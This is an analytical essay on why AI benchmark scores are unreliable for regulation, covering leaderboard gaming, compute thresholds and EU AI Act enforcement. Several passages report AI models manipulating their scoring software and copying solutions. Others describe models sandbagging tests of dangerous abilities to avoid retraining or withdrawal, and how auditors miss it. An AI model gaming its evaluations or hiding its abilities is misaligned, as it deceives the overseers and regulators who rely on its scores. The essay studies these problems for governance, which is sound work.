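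Private testing also gives developers data to train on. Singh and colleagues increased the Arena's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, keeping the total amount of data fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not carry over to the Arena site. The experiment is still good evidence that training on prompts like those in a test can double a model's score on that test.

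Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena has a reputation to protect. LMArena says that every developer may test private variants, and that it tested nine for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the complaint of favouritism, but a developer that tests more variants still gets a larger advantage.

The same method works on ordinary benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a score of 70% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so publishing only the best score from ten equally good variants could add up to 5 points. The increase would usually be smaller because the variants answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. But a developer can run these tests on its own computers, where no leaderboard operator can count the attempts.

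### The Llama 4 case

Meta's launch text for Llama 4 Maverick, which Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*, advertised a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version", enough for second place on the LMArena leaderboard. The downloadable version was different and came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Many models had nearly the same rating, so the drop in rank somewhat exaggerates the difference.

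LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The experimental version tended to write longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. With a statistical correction for length and formatting, it fell from second to fifth place, so style explained part of its high ranking. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

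Meta told the press that it experiments with all kinds of versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled the version correctly. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that the company had trained on test sets. He attributed the uneven quality users noticed to hosting services that had not yet set up the models properly.

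Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview. LeCun had little to do with the project and was leaving Meta after disagreements with the company, so his account isn't decisive, but it fits what Meta disclosed in its launch text. No comparable evidence supports the allegation about test sets.

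Even without luck or contamination, the rating of 1417 was misleading. It may have accurately measured how much voters liked the experimental version, but customers could not get that version and might reasonably have assumed that the rating described the one they could download.

### Scoring software that gives marks for nothing

Tests of agents have an additional weakness, because an agent runs commands on a computer and may be able to interfere with the software that scores it. A University of California, Berkeley team led by Hao Wang built an agent to look for such weaknesses in eight well-known agent benchmarks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that without solving any tasks, the agent got full or nearly full marks on six benchmarks and scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

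According to the team, this happens because the benchmarks don't properly isolate the scoring software from the agent. The result doesn't show that any developer's published score is false, since the researchers set out to break the tests and an ordinary agent trying to do its task may never behave this way. But people often trust a high score because the tasks seem too hard to pass by accident. The result removes that reason, because an agent can score 100% on these benchmarks with no ability at the tasks.

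Models sometimes exploit such weaknesses without being told to. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet manipulated scoring, and that they did so in every attempt at certain research tasks where the model could see how the scoring worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Even if the developer did not want this behaviour, it benefits from the higher score unless someone reads the records of the run.

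Benchmark designers can check for the most basic fault by running an agent that does no useful work and confirming that it scores zero. They can also keep the answers and the scoring software on a separate machine. The Berkeley team has built a scanner called BenchJack that looks for weaknesses automatically.

### What each remedy fixes

Fresh questions are the best protection against memorised answers. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each of its programming problems appeared, so a tester can use only those newer than a model's training data. But questions soon become old, so someone has to keep writing new ones of the same difficulty. Fresh questions also don't stop a developer from training a model on the same format.

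Private questions can also leak during the test. When a tester sends them to a model on its developer's servers, the developer receives a copy. Singh and colleagues note that companies that host their own models get every prompt that Arena users send to those models. A regulator would therefore have to get a binding promise that the developer won't keep the questions, or run the model on the regulator's own computers.

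Blocking internet access stops a model from looking up answers, provided the tester also removes solutions from the test computer. The model can still use answers it memorised during training. Blocking access also makes the test less realistic, because programmers normally use the internet. An offline score may therefore understate what a model can do in practice.

To prevent selective reporting, Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to permanently publish the score of every submitted variant and to limit how many a developer can test at once, for instance to three. Readers who knew that a score was the best of ten could then allow for the expected inflation of 1.5 standard errors. Arena, formerly LMArena, has adopted a weaker remedy. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets developers test several private variants and shares the results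 only with them. When a tested model becomes public, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

New votes correct for luck, since a variant that was lucky in the first round is no more likely than others to be lucky in the next, but the correction is gradual if Arena combines old and new votes. If a model's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, 2,000 new votes reduce the excess to about 6 points. New votes don't correct for a style that voters like, because the next voters will probably like it too. The policy does more to prevent substitutions like Llama 4's. A developer that releases a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it is different.

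Ganhotra proposes a more general rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the benchmark, which items they removed, what they did to limit contamination, what hidden requirements the tests contain and how much uncertainty remains. Any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest should have its own score.

A score on the sound tasks alone could change how people read the overall score. A model that scores 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified would have solved about 97% of the sound tasks if it passed none of the 82 faulty ones, and the benchmark would be almost saturated. If 31 of its successes came from faulty tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound ones. OpenAI published its findings on both SWE-bench tests but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't calculate the score on the sound tasks.

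A fully public audit trail would show developers exactly which hidden requirements the tests check, and future models may learn them from the web. Ganhotra's rule would have to deal with this problem, which a benchmark's owner could avoid by publishing the faulty tasks' identifiers and giving the details only to auditors.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for benchmarks that companies build and keep private. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal programming test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing how it had built or checked the test. Keeping the test private may well protect it from contamination, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the tasks are sound or how many model variants the company tried before choosing one to release.

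## How developers can lower scores to stay below a legal threshold

When a high benchmark score triggers legal duties, a developer may want to keep its model's score low, and the model can then be more capable than the score suggests. Heim and Koessler give this as one reason to use training compute as the first legal filter, since they consider it much harder to manipulate.

### Why cutting compute costs ability

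Heim and Koessler argue that a developer might lower a model's benchmark score without much effect on what the model can do. Using less compute, however, produces a weaker and less risky model if the design and training method stay the same.

Cutting compute puts a developer at a considerable disadvantage. According to Heim and Koessler, the compute used to train notable models was doubling roughly every six months. A developer that had planned to use 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but stopped just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore fall about six months behind that trend.

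A given amount of training compute produces the same level of ability only while the training method stays the same. Better methods reach that level with less compute, which Heim and Koessler call natural progress rather than circumvention. Their view is reasonable because a developer would adopt a better method anyway and could combine it with more compute. A developer that stays below the threshold still gives up the ability that the extra compute would have added.

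Heim and Koessler's argument is weaker on what counts as training compute. They recommend counting only the main training run, although they cite estimates that later improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. A developer that stops the main run at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could then have a model as capable as one trained on 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP without those improvements. A recital of the EU AI Act suggests counting fine-tuning too, but Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually uses about 1% of the compute of the main run. They argue that a regulator can set the threshold lower to allow for later improvements, and that these rarely let a model catch up with one trained on many times more compute.

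The claim that a developer can lower a model's score without reducing its ability is most convincing for a public benchmark with fixed questions. It is less convincing if the regulator also uses hidden questions and ordinary tasks that need the same skill. A model that does badly on all of these is also worse for customers, much as it would be if the developer had cut compute. To keep a fully capable product, the developer has to make the model do badly only on the test, and the regulator can then look for a gap between its performance there and elsewhere.

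Lowering scores also works only if the scores affect the developer's legal duties, which they often don't under the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, whatever its scores. Heim and Koessler want to keep compute as the first filter and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Low scores wouldn't get a model past the compute filter, but developers would still have a motive to underperform on the later tests, because a low score could save them the cost of safeguards.

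### Forms of underperformance

Research has shown that a developer can train a model to do badly on particular tests without removing the ability those tests measure, and that this can be hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors misjudged three of the five models they examined.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and test it badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a cybersecurity benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a better scaffold from another project, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts. Nothing suggests that the first testers wanted a low score, but a developer that did could use a plain scaffold and say, perhaps truthfully, that it was the standard one.

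A developer can also lower its score by choosing which evaluations to run and which version of a model to test. Heim and Koessler warn that companies may pick the evaluations that suit them. A developer could also submit a version with strict safeguards, whose refusals count as wrong answers, and sell a different one. This would be the reverse of the Llama 4 case. Because scores vary by chance, a developer can also test several equally good variants and submit only the lowest score.

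Finally, a model may underperform of its own accord. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy institute IAPS, suggests that a model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities may hide them because a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models scored lower after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of such research, describes two well-known studies in which researchers had either instructed the model to give wrong answers or told it that a high score would count against it. These experiments show that models can act on such information, but not how often they would underperform without prompting.

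No developer is publicly known to have lowered its scores to avoid a rule. Heim and Koessler treat it as a possibility, as does the Joint Research Centre report discussed below. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that developers wouldn't do it, because hardly any law has yet attached duties to a particular score, and a developer that succeeded would leave no public record.

### Replies from the Joint Research Centre report

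In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a threshold based on a basket of benchmarks. They expect a developer that wants to stay below it to underperform on whichever benchmark lowers the total most, and they suggest several countermeasures. The three experts wrote the report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but it gives their own opinion, not the Commission's.

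One objection to the idea that developers would deliberately lower their scores is that a low score damages a developer's reputation with customers. This is a serious cost for a company that sells a coding or general-purpose model. A developer with sales of €2 billion would lose €20 million if its sales fell by 1%.

Concern for reputation does not stop developers from lowering their scores on tests of dangerous abilities that customers never see. It may even encourage them to do so, because a developer that announces a low score on a test of pathogen knowledge will look responsible.

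The deterrent also weakens as a benchmark ages. Some leading developers no longer report scores on MMLU or MATH-500, and the proposed basket contains tests closely related to these. Customers can't punish a low score if developers have stopped publishing results for that test or send the score only to the regulator.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise scores or to lower them. A rule aimed only at contamination would miss training meant to lower scores. But developers can also train on similar questions, which raised scores in the experiments on reworded duplicates and might lower them too. A rule against any training intended to lower a score would cover both kinds of training, though the regulator would have to prove what the developer intended.

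To prevent weak elicitation, Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to specify exactly how to run each test. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the model would reason step by step without seeing worked examples, at a temperature of 1, and the score would be the average of three runs. This leaves little room for a deliberately bad set-up. For agent tests, the proposal only requires the scaffold to include a command line, a Python tool and a file editor, and they concede that weak elicitation may be easier on these tests.

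### What statistics and insiders can reveal

The proposal says that statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose forbidden training, but it doesn't describe the analysis. A regulator could compare a model's scores on the public questions with its scores on hidden ones of equal difficulty, as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest for detecting sandbagging. The same comparison is used to test for contamination, but a contaminated model does better on the public questions, while a sandbagging model does better on the hidden ones.

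Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75%, but it scores 60% on the 198 public questions of GPQA Diamond. If it scores 75% on 198 hidden questions, the gap of 15 points is more than three times its standard error of 4.6 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But a developer could stay below a threshold of 70% with a public score of 68%, and the resulting gap of 7 points could easily be chance. Even with 1,000 hidden questions, the gap would fall just short of statistical significance, because the public set still has only 198. Contamination can also hide the gap, since memorised answers raise the public score.

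A score far below the level expected from blind guessing would be more suspicious, because a model has to know some of the answers to avoid them so consistently. On a four-option test with 198 questions, scores below about 19% are unlikely to occur by chance. Even a score that low doesn't prove deliberate underperformance, since badly formatted answers can also produce it.

*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of risks that mentions evasion of the EU AI Act's thresholds, lists further warning signs. A model may perform unevenly on tasks of equal difficulty, reason correctly but give a wrong final answer, or do worse on benchmarks than on real work. All of these signs also have innocent explanations, so they are better grounds for further investigation than for a fine. Claude and Gemini models, for example, perform unevenly because they specialise.

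Whistleblowers can supply evidence of intent that statistics can't, but the chance that someone reports a scheme depends on how many people know about it. If ten employees know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with about 4% if only two know. Training a model to underperform would probably involve a team, while one or two people can decide to test it with a plain scaffold, and they may not regard that as wrongdoing.

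### When the regulator's own result counts

Under the most useful proposed rule, the regulator's score would replace the developer's if it was substantially higher. The regulator wouldn't have to prove bad faith, because the higher score would apply whether the developer had cheated or tested the model badly.

Hobbhahn and colleagues weaken this rule by requiring the regulator to have used the same methods that the developer claims to have used. The rule then applies to a developer that misreports its method but not to one that openly uses a weak scaffold. In the GPT-4 Turbo case, the 71% would not have replaced the 5%, because the two scores came from different scaffolds. Without the condition, though, a developer could follow the procedure fully and still fall under the law because a regulator found a better prompt. Hobbhahn and colleagues also point out that their method needs only relative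 differences between models, not each model's best possible performance.

As a compromise, the regulator could test the model with any set-up that the developer offers to customers or uses for its own published scores. The developer would know these set-ups in advance and couldn't reasonably call them unfair. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would put more of the burden on developers. A developer relying on a low score would have to explain why its elicitation was adequate, and outside experts would review the explanation. If they weren't convinced, the low score wouldn't count as evidence that the model lacked the ability.

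The table shows how far the regulator gets by repeating a test with the developer's declared method.

| Form of underperformance | Does repeating the test expose it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|
| Training for low scores | No, the model underperforms again | Hidden questions, insiders |
| Weak elicitation | Only if the developer misreported its method | A stronger set-up |
| Favourable tests or version | Yes, if the regulator chooses the tests and uses the version on sale | Records of unpublished runs |
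| Model's own underperformance | Often not | Uneven results, the model's written reasoning |

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the emission controls fully on only then, so repeating the test failed to expose the cheating. In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published measurements made on the road with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both cars had met the limit in the laboratory. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally accused the company of cheating in about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The equivalent of a road test for an AI model is to compare its benchmark scores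 with its performance on the work that customers give it.

A regulator needs good access to the model for such tests. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights and source code, and to everything the developer's employees can use. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission may also have the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see what the evaluators are testing.

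Evaluators with access to the weights can also train the model further. Barnett and Thiergart note that this might overcome underperformance where people can supply examples of the right answers. Further training can't bring out a skill that nobody knows how to demonstrate, such as finding a kind of security flaw that no human has discovered.

### Which conduct Article 101 covers

The EU AI Act already provides for fines, but it has no specific offence of deliberately scoring low. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the current text. The Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently in one of these ways:

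- It infringed the relevant provisions of the Act.
- It failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- It failed to carry out a measure that the Commission had requested.
- It failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

Deliberate underperformance could fall under the first item because of the duty to notify. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model having high-impact capabilities, or of knowing that it will have them. A developer that uses a low score to hide these capabilities and doesn't notify the Commission breaks this rule. The Commission would have to show that the model had them. This could be difficult for a model below the compute threshold, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison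 with the most advanced models and doesn't set a score.

Misleading information may be easier to prove. If the Commission asks for test results and the developer sends a score it knows to be far too low, without explaining how it obtained the score, the second item plainly applies. It is less clear whether the item covers a misleading score that a developer volunteers, because the wording can mean any misleading information or only information supplied in reply to a request.

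The Commission can fine a developer for negligence, so it doesn't always have to prove a plan to evade the law. A developer that tested its model with a scaffold far worse than the one in its own product might be negligent even if it didn't intend to score low. The same could apply if a model underperformed without being trained to, and the developer saw the signs but didn't investigate. A fine would be hard to justify if the developer had no reason to suspect anything. Breaking Hobbhahn and colleagues' ban on training on test questions could count as an infringement only if the ban became a binding rule.

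A developer that keeps its model out of the systemic-risk category also makes an official evaluation less likely. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the AI Office, the Commission's department for the Act, may evaluate a model. The Office may investigate systemic risks, but only in models that already count as posing them. It may evaluate any other model only to check whether the provider complies with the Act, and only if the information it has requested is insufficient.

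The Commission can partly counter this by designating a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, training data and number of users as well as its capabilities, so a low benchmark score does not guarantee exemption.

### Whether the fine is large enough to deter

If F is the fine and q the chance that the Commission detects and punishes the conduct, the expected fine is

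E = q × F

A developer with a turnover of €2 billion faces a fine of up to 3% of that turnover, or €60 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €12 million. If the developer considers only this fine, it has a financial incentive to lower its scores when staying below the threshold saves it more than the expected fine.

| Worldwide turnover | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance of detection |
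|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | At most €3 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | At most €3 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | At most €12 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | At most €300 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is more than 3% of turnover, reaching 15% for the smallest company in the table. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 11*, interprets the 3% as applying to the whole corporate group's turnover. On that reading, a small AI laboratory owned by a company with a turnover of €50 billion would face the €1.5 billion limit.

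The actual fine may be well below the maximum, because the Commission has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted and whether the fine is proportionate. Suppose evasion saves the €2 billion developer €20 million. At the maximum fine, the chance of detection has to exceed one in three to make evasion unprofitable. If the Commission usually imposes half the maximum, the chance has to exceed two in three.

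Nobody knows the real chance of detection, and the 20% is only an illustration. The Commission can begin requesting documents and information on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's page *Article 91*, so there is little experience to go by. The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, and if the conduct continues, that period starts only when the conduct stops. A scheme that ran for six years, as Volkswagen's did, would therefore still be punishable.

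Besides fining a provider, the Commission may ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the provision reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* page. If a model that brings in €400 million a year leaves the market for six months, the developer loses €200 million in sales. At the same 20% chance, the expected loss is €40 million, more than three times the expected fine. But the Commission may request such a measure only where it is necessary and appropriate, which would be hard to argue for a model whose only fault was a missing notification.

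The Commission can't raise the maximum fine without a change in the law, but it can raise the chance of detection by running more of its own tests. For the €2 billion developer, an increase from 20% to 40% would double the maximum expected fine to €24 million, enough to outweigh savings of €20 million.

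## What laws and safety policies use benchmarks for

Whether a developer gains anything from a low benchmark score depends on how the score is used. Lawmakers can use benchmarks to decide which models a law covers, but so far they have mostly used the amount of compute instead. Once a rule covers a model, the developer may use test results to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers have relied on benchmarks for this, but the leading models now pass many of those tests, so the results can't show that the capability is absent.

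### Coverage under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document their models. If a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Compute is the main criterion for both tiers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either produce language or turn text into images or video. The model's capabilities take precedence over its training compute, so a versatile model below the threshold is still general-purpose, and one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP isn't if it can only transcribe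 speech. The Commission may also use benchmarks in future to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Under Article 51, a model can enter the systemic-risk tier in two ways. It qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which are assessed using tools that include "indicators and benchmarks". The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's reach. According to Heim and Koessler, the Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the market, so a popular model with middling benchmark scores could also enter the tier.

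Article 51 names no benchmark or score. The only number that automatically puts a model in the tier is the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected this threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because officials with limited resources need a definite cutoff.

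Compute also suits the Act's timetable, which starts before any benchmark results could be ready. A developer should estimate its compute before the main training run starts and must notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to cross the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains the method.

The compute threshold is fixed, but the Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to rise as the best models improve. If training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, the largest training run will go from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years, and a model at the threshold will then have a sixteenth of the leader's compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months. They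 can't all be among the most advanced, so the presumption increasingly covers models that don't fit the definition of high-impact capabilities.

### Arguing that a model is not among the most advanced

Benchmarks have their clearest role in EU law when a provider contests the presumption. Under Article 52, the provider of a model that crosses the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because it lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission asks providers to support this argument with benchmark results, either actual or forecast from how scores rise with scale. It also strongly advises them to describe the model's architecture, training data and the tools they expect it to use.

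The provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the compute threshold, so a provider that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP should have an easier case than one that used 10²⁶. A provider can't leave the tier by pointing to safeguards, such as the model's refusal of dangerous requests, because the Commission takes the view that a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing and reducing.

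A provider that files an argument must still meet its duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a provider that neglects them has risked a fine since 2 August 2026. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end then, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially or it learns that the decision rested on misleading information.

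Suppose a new model scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the best model scores 174. At 13 points a year, the 29-point gap is more than two years of progress, so the provider could reasonably say that its model is not among the most advanced. At 165, the gap would be only about eight months and the case much weaker. The Commission's guidelines don't set a minimum gap, name the benchmarks or prescribe a harness. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, calls the criteria "qualitative and discretionary". That discretion lets the Commission discount a doubtful score, but it makes the outcome hard for a provider to predict.

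A provider that contests the presumption has to rely on low scores, which are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Forecasts of a model's capabilities are even weaker evidence, and Heim and Koessler consider them highly unreliable because forecasters disagree widely. The duty to re-notify limits the harm from a bad forecast, as long as someone tests the finished model properly.

### The unused power to add benchmarks

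The Commission could make these rules more precise through delegated acts, a form of secondary EU law. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it "shall adopt" such acts to change the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks as technology develops. There is no sign that it has done so. When the guidelines appeared in July 2025, only compute could trigger the presumption.

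LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from early 2026 in which the Commission included a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but moved the criteria for systemic risk down its list. It was unclear whether this ruled out adopting the criteria in 2026. By April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to updating the compute threshold either, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that amendments that took effect in July postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models in force.

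### Compute and revenue in American state laws

California, New York and Illinois also do without benchmarks, and use compute combined with revenue to decide which developers their laws cover. California's law, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

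A company's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of what its model can do. A start-up with annual sales of $100 million could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for the final training run would cost about $140 million, which investors might well provide. The model could be as capable as a larger company's, and the start-up could still avoid California's heaviest duties.

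The 10²⁶ figure also appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order set a second threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a specialised model might be dangerous despite modest compute. Heim and Koessler doubt that this approach works for narrow biological tools. Such tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and their ability depends much more on data quality. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers.

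### Compute and benchmarks compared

Heim and Koessler compare the two measures on several features that matter to a regulator. The table shows their main results, along with the later evidence on saturation.

| | Training compute | Benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to risk | Distant, because it predicts ability only roughly | Closer, but still indirect |
| Ease of measurement | A fairly simple calculation | Costly and sensitive to the set-up |
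| Availability before training | Developers can estimate it | Unreliable forecasts only |
| Outside verification | Cloud companies can confirm chip use | Testers need access and expertise |
| Durability | The unit stays the same, but its meaning drifts | Individual tests saturate |

Benchmarks are clearly the closer measure of risk, but neither measure accounts for how many people want to misuse a model or how well society can defend itself. Two models with the same score can therefore pose different risks if one appears after hospitals and power companies have improved their defences.

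Compute is easier to measure, although Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method. They consider the details unimportant because compute grows so quickly that an error of 30% equals only about two months of growth. Such an error could still determine whether a model near the threshold falls under the law, since a model that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear to have used 1.2 × 10²⁵. Using benchmarks first requires choosing a test. Heim and Koessler point to three competing mathematics tests, MATH, MGSM and GSM8K, as a sign that researchers don't agree on what an adequate evaluation is.

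A company that rents out chips can confirm how much computing a developer used without seeing the model's design, whereas checking a benchmark score may require running the test again. Publishing the score can also reveal how far a developer's methods have advanced. Heim and Koessler also worried in 2024 that regulators lacked the expertise for such testing. That concern is weaker now that government institutes such as CAISI run their own tests and the Commission can demand access to models.

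Because of these differences, Heim and Koessler want compute to be the first filter, with capability tests only afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a similar filter, requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. A platform with that many users is worth examining but not necessarily harmful.

### Why compute is becoming a worse proxy

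Compute is a crude filter that is acceptable only while it identifies the right models, and Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argue that it is becoming less reliable. When the EU drafted its AI Act, developers spent 90–99% of training compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. They now also use reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length and can add much more ability than pre-training for the same amount of compute.

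OpenAI's o1 shows how large the effect can be. On its high reasoning setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of the original pre-training compute. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and o1 also uses more compute for each answer. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved similarly, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition, after reasoning training that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

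The EU's rule for companies that modify someone else's model could miss a gain of this kind. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company could therefore add reasoning training on the scale of o1's without becoming a provider.

Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pre-training compute, it overtakes pre-training in about seven months, even if it grows tenfold only every five months. Growth that fast can't last long, but it undermines Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run. The EU's threshold counts cumulative compute and so includes reasoning training, but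 it weights every operation equally, wherever the developer used it.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher", can keep a capable model below a compute threshold because most rules count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. If a teacher took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the same ratio applied, the student would need only 9 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. DistilBERT was a small language model with much narrower abilities than today's models, so developers may not achieve the same ratio with a frontier model. But distillation is now common among leading developers, and Meta used it for its smaller Llama 4 models.

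Tools add ability without any training compute, and better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If the compute needed halves every year, a law aimed at a fixed level of ability would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. Over the same period, a law aimed at the leading models would have to raise its threshold to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to keep up with growth in the largest training runs. The two thresholds would then be 64 times apart, so lawmakers need to decide which aim they are pursuing before they can update the number sensibly.

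Heim and Koessler suggest that a law meant to cover the leading developers could set its threshold at a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. If that compute grows fourfold a year, the threshold would cover developers up to about 20 months behind the leader in compute, and it would update automatically. It would still miss distilled models and those that rely heavily on better methods.

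Caputo is more broadly concerned that regulators have relied on having only a few leading companies to watch, identifiable by their enormous demand for chips. If ability comes increasingly from other sources, more companies may reach the frontier. When he wrote in January 2025, reports suggested that larger pre-training runs were yielding disappointing models, though he noted that experts disagreed about this. His argument holds even if pre-training continues to help, as long as other methods let smaller companies catch up.

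Epoch AI doesn't recommend abandoning compute as a criterion for regulation, because the developers that spend the most on compute will probably keep producing the strongest models. It is therefore still useful for finding most of the models that deserve scrutiny. Its main errors are covering older or weaker models with large training runs and missing strong models with small ones. Capability tests could correct both errors, but a regulator could safely exempt a model only if its low scores were credible.

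### What a low score can rule out

Developers face the same difficulty when they use tests to justify releasing a model. Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes them as reasoning that a model must be safe to release if it can't do dangerous things, and that it presumably can't help anyone make a biological weapon if it can't pass a biology quiz. The quiz is a proxy, a harmless substitute for a dangerous task that nobody would want to test directly.

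This reasoning assumes that any model that could help make the weapon could also pass the quiz, and that the tested model fails it even when testers bring out its full ability. Testers can never be certain of the second assumption, because they can't know that they have found the best set-up. If a developer tests a model with a plain prompt and a user later gives it a search tool, the low score is weak evidence of what that user can do.

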